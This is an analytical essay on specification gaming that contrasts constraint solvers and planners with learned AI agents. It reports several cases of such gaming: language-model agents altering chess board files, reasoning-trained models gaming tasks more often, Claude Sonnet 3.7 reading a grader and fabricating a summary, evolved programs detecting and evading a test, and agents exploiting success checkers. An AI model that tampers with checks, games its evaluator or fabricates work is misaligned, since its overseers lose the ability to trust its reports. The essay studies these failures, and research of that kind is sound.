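A stronger search can make an unintended answer more likely. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that exploits a slight misspecification, while a weaker one misses it and stays closer to what the designer wanted. In a lens design example from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, an evolutionary search produced an optical system that scored twice as well as the two families of designs an earlier optimiser had found. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In another project, physicists wanted low-energy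 arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which their energy model had not ruled out.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour, mostly in trained systems, and concludes that gaming can occur in any system that maximises an objective. Examples from solvers extend this conclusion to systems with no training. The cases in both anecdote collections were chosen for being surprising, so neither collection shows how often a search goes wrong.

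### Variables left out of the objective

Extreme answers such as the 20-metre lens have a general explanation. Russell (2014) writes in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. *Edge instantiation* adds that this tendency is systematic, not merely the result of an ambiguous instruction, because the highest-scoring solution tends to lie at an edge of the space of possibilities.

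The "often" in Russell's claim is needed because not every variable goes to an extreme. On the map of Australia, Tasmania's colour affects nothing else, so a solver has no reason to prefer any colour. A variable moves to an extreme when changing it helps the objective, usually because the variable and the objective compete for something limited. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* adds that the claim is likely to hold when the optimiser pushes the objective's own variables to unusual values, but may not hold when those variables need only reach plausible ones.

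Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of the claim in a model with explicit assumptions. The state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility increases with each of them. Increasing any attribute uses part of a shared budget, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot receives a stand-in objective, or proxy, that increases with each of J attributes (J < L) and does not depend on the others. The robot changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as the budget allows.

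Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest value. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would rise, so the state could not have been final.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, that revenue and engagement start at 1, and that diversity and well-being start at 7. If the system shifts resources evenly, it passes through these states:

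| State | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| end | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the designer benefits from the proxy, since the site was earning little and could lose some diversity without much harm. Utility peaks when all four attributes are equal. After that, the proxy keeps rising, but utility falls to below its starting level.

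The floor of zero limits the loss in this example, but the second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. The main condition is, roughly, that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or unwanted. If this holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility to or below any given level, however low. The result holds for any method that fully optimises the proxy, so it does not depend on learning.

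Many solver problems do not meet these assumptions. The exam timetable has no shared budget, and an ordinary planner stops once the goal holds instead of pushing it further. Dantzig's diet comes closer to meeting them, with calories as the budget. So the model explains why some omissions are so harmful, but it doesn't show that all of them are.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid the loss. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises only when utility does, but this is hard to arrange when nobody has listed those attributes. Or the person can regularly replace the proxy with one based on the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. An author who inspects each answer and repairs the specification does something similar.

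### The dispute over the word "gaming"

People who write constraint models for a living might object to the word "gaming", which suggests a player who understands a rule and looks for a way around it. The ward manager got exactly one person, as requested, and programmers would call the mistake in the request a bug.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make a related objection to research on whether language models scheme against their users. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into anecdotes. They warn against attributing behaviour to complex mental processes when a simpler explanation is available. A SAT solver's behaviour always has a simpler explanation, since anyone can trace how it reached its answer.

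The definition of specification gaming doesn't require a mind. Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, so they could agree that the rota contains a bug. But the word "bug" leaves out that optimisation favours answers that exploit the mistake. If a limit is missing from an optimisation problem and the answers beyond it score higher, a solver that guarantees the optimum will return one of them every time, whereas a bug in a payroll program does harm when somebody's data happen to trigger it.

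The objection also assumes that a more careful author would have avoided the problem. Dharna and colleagues reply that experienced developers expect most reward functions to have loopholes and still distrust them after extensive testing. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts between people, which also leave things out, and argues that misspecification is fundamental and not merely the result of poor engineering. The argument is more convincing for open-ended tasks than for small formal ones like the exam timetable, where adding nine clauses left exactly the six intended solutions.

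"Modelling error" is therefore the better term when the search did not favour the bad answer, as in a vacuous pass or an arbitrary choice among solutions. "Gaming" is useful when the search did favour it, provided that nobody takes the word to imply a motive. "Gaming" also shouldn't cover every failure. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), on the blog Schneier on Security, distinguishes literal, genie-like compliance from plain failure, such as supplying second-quarter figures when asked for the third quarter's. A solver fault is the equivalent of plain failure.

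"Reward hacking", which many researchers use as a synonym for specification gaming, fits solvers less well. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* explains that, in one common sense, the term means undesired behaviour that earns a high reward under the function used in training, so nobody can diagnose it without reference to the training process. A solver has no such function. Byrnes, in *steve2152's Shortform*, similarly questions why people call lying and cheating by OpenAI's model o3 "reward hacking". When a user just types a request, it may be unclear what score the model is supposed to be maximising. Solvers are easier to judge in this respect because the specification is written down and a separate program can check that the answer satisfies it.

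Even with an exact specification, whether a solution counts as gaming or welcome ingenuity depends on the specification's author. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as Move 37, AlphaGo's surprising and effective move in its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol, and say there is no objective way to separate the two. A ward manager may likewise decide that an unexpected rota is better than the one they had in mind.

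### What a solver cannot reach

A SAT solver can be applied to any problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that a program can efficiently translate any such problem into a Boolean formula that is satisfiable exactly when the problem has a solution. The same solver can therefore schedule exams, look for design errors in a chip and search for a combinatorial object.

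This universality concerns what people can encode, but any particular formula has a fixed list of variables. Each constraint depends only on some of those variables, which the textbook section *4.8 Optimization* calls the constraint's scope. The solver for the exam timetable can put any exam in any slot, but it cannot edit the constraints, move the school holidays or persuade a teacher to accept a bad timetable, because no variable represents those actions.

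The same narrowness means the solver doesn't account for harm outside the encoding. If the room for slot 2 has no wheelchair access and the specification doesn't mention this, the solver treats a timetable that sends a wheelchair user there the same as one that doesn't. It may therefore return a timetable that keeps the student out of the exam, even though it cannot use the omission to its advantage.

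In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) expect the problem to change as planners use models learned from data. Unlike someone who builds a model by hand for one task, someone who writes a goal for a learned model may not know all the model's facts or what they refer to. For example, they may not know how small an object must be for the model to classify it as "small". Users without training may also expect the planner to use common sense to fill in what they leave out of the goal.

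The more facts a planning model includes, the easier it is to write an incomplete goal. If a model has 10 true-or-false facts and the goal fixes two of them, up to 2⁸ = 256 end states satisfy the goal. With 100 facts, the limit is 2⁹⁸. Many of these states may be unreachable, but the author has far more to consider, and the planner may have more ways to achieve the goal.

Klassen and colleagues note that a rich vocabulary can also help. If the model can represent a broken vase, the planner can try to leave the vase intact even when the goal doesn't mention it, for instance by changing as few facts as possible. The danger is greatest when a model represents many possible changes but the planner considers only the goal. Their position paper reports no measurements of the risk, and the experiments on side effects described earlier used handmade models.

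A search can affect things outside its formal task if it tests candidates by running them. In a program-repair experiment described in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched target files on the computer. One candidate deleted the target files when it ran, and the test then gave full marks to every program, including clearly broken ones. Krakovna and colleagues note that task designers commonly assume the system cannot alter its own specification. That assumption failed here even though the search involved no learned agent. A SAT solver does not run its candidate assignments, so it cannot delete a file in this way.

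### What learning adds

A chess engine searches only legal moves, since its formal task contains no other actions. In a 2025 experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues, language-model agents with wider access had to play against the strong chess engine Stockfish, and some altered the files that recorded the position.

Summerfield and colleagues report that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8%. They accept that o3 often cheated, but criticise the experiment for also counting some unexpected moves as hacks, since these may just be bad moves. The experiment tested models in a particular setup, so it doesn't measure how often agents tamper with files in ordinary use.

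Restricting a program to moves in a game does not always confine its effects to the game. In a 1997 university competition, programs played a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, a neural network produced by evolution, had no access to its opponents' files, but it won by placing its mark extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the new position, ran out of memory and crashed, so they forfeited.

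A trained model can also carry behaviour that training rewarded into new tasks, whereas a solver works only from the specification it is given. In a footnote quoted in the discussion of *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. METR therefore interprets cheating there as evidence that the models learned to cheat during training.

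Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this idea with four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was the first with additional training for reasoning, including reinforcement learning. The tests covered coding, sales, customer service and other work. The second model gamed the specification more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding tests and 43% in the others. Part of the difference may come from ability, since some of the earlier models made too little progress on complicated tasks to exploit them. The researchers also could not tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits or encouraged a style of reasoning that led to them.

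Solvers and learned models also respond differently to repairs. In the exam timetable, the "not both" clauses made double sittings impossible. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues explicitly told models not to use the exploit under test, gaming fell to almost zero in the sales task but changed much less in coding tasks where one test expected a wrong answer. Developers of a real system would rarely know every exploit in advance, so they could not write such precise instructions.

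A learned agent may also find out how its work will be evaluated. In one task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to process several files, one of which was empty. It read the grading program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of the missing article. A constraint solver could also return a false summary if the specification required only a certain format, but it would not look for the grading program first. Some models mentioned, very rarely, that they might be undergoing a test, but text alone cannot show how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

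Selection can adapt programs to an evaluator without anyone training them to understand what a test is. In an experiment with evolving computer programs, Charles Ofria wanted to prevent mutations from making the programs copy themselves faster. He tested each mutated program separately and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Programs then evolved that stopped copying themselves when given the test's fixed inputs. After Ofria randomised the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test.

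### Whether search-based tools are safer than agents

There are good reasons to trust a solver more than an agent with the same task. The encoding limits what the solver can choose, a second program can check the answer, and a new constraint reliably removes the answers it forbids. A solver also has no goals that could survive a correction to the specification. An agent that can run commands has options nobody has listed, and telling it not to use them may only reduce how often it does.

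These advantages apply more to the search than to the effects of using its results. A solver's bad timetable can disrupt a school, and a synthesized controller can block other machines while satisfying every line of its specification. A proof that the result meets its specification may even lead people to check it less carefully. Solvers also lack the common sense to catch a missing constraint. A language model asked for a diet would probably take into account that nobody can eat 200 bouillon cubes a day, even if the user hadn't said so.

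The evidence on whether learned knowledge prevents gaming is mixed. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned the computer game Minecraft from videos of human players and then practised with rewards. One agent found a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted. It received the reward but could not use the item to make better tools. A version trained only on the first few minutes of human play did not do this, possibly because it had a stronger habit of crafting basic items properly.

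In another game, NetHack, knowledge from a language model seems to have helped an agent find an exploit that earlier algorithms had missed. The agent had to reach a character called the Oracle deep in a dungeon, and its recorded success rate was 40%. But it stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters change their appearance at random. Often, a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it.

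The choice is also becoming less clear-cut because agents can write specifications and call solvers themselves. If an agent can change the constraints until the solver reports success, the system is no longer confined to what the solver can do. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore require checks that the agent cannot modify, and the vericoding benchmark prevents models from editing the specification they have to meet. These measures prevent tampering but do not add requirements that the specification's author left out.
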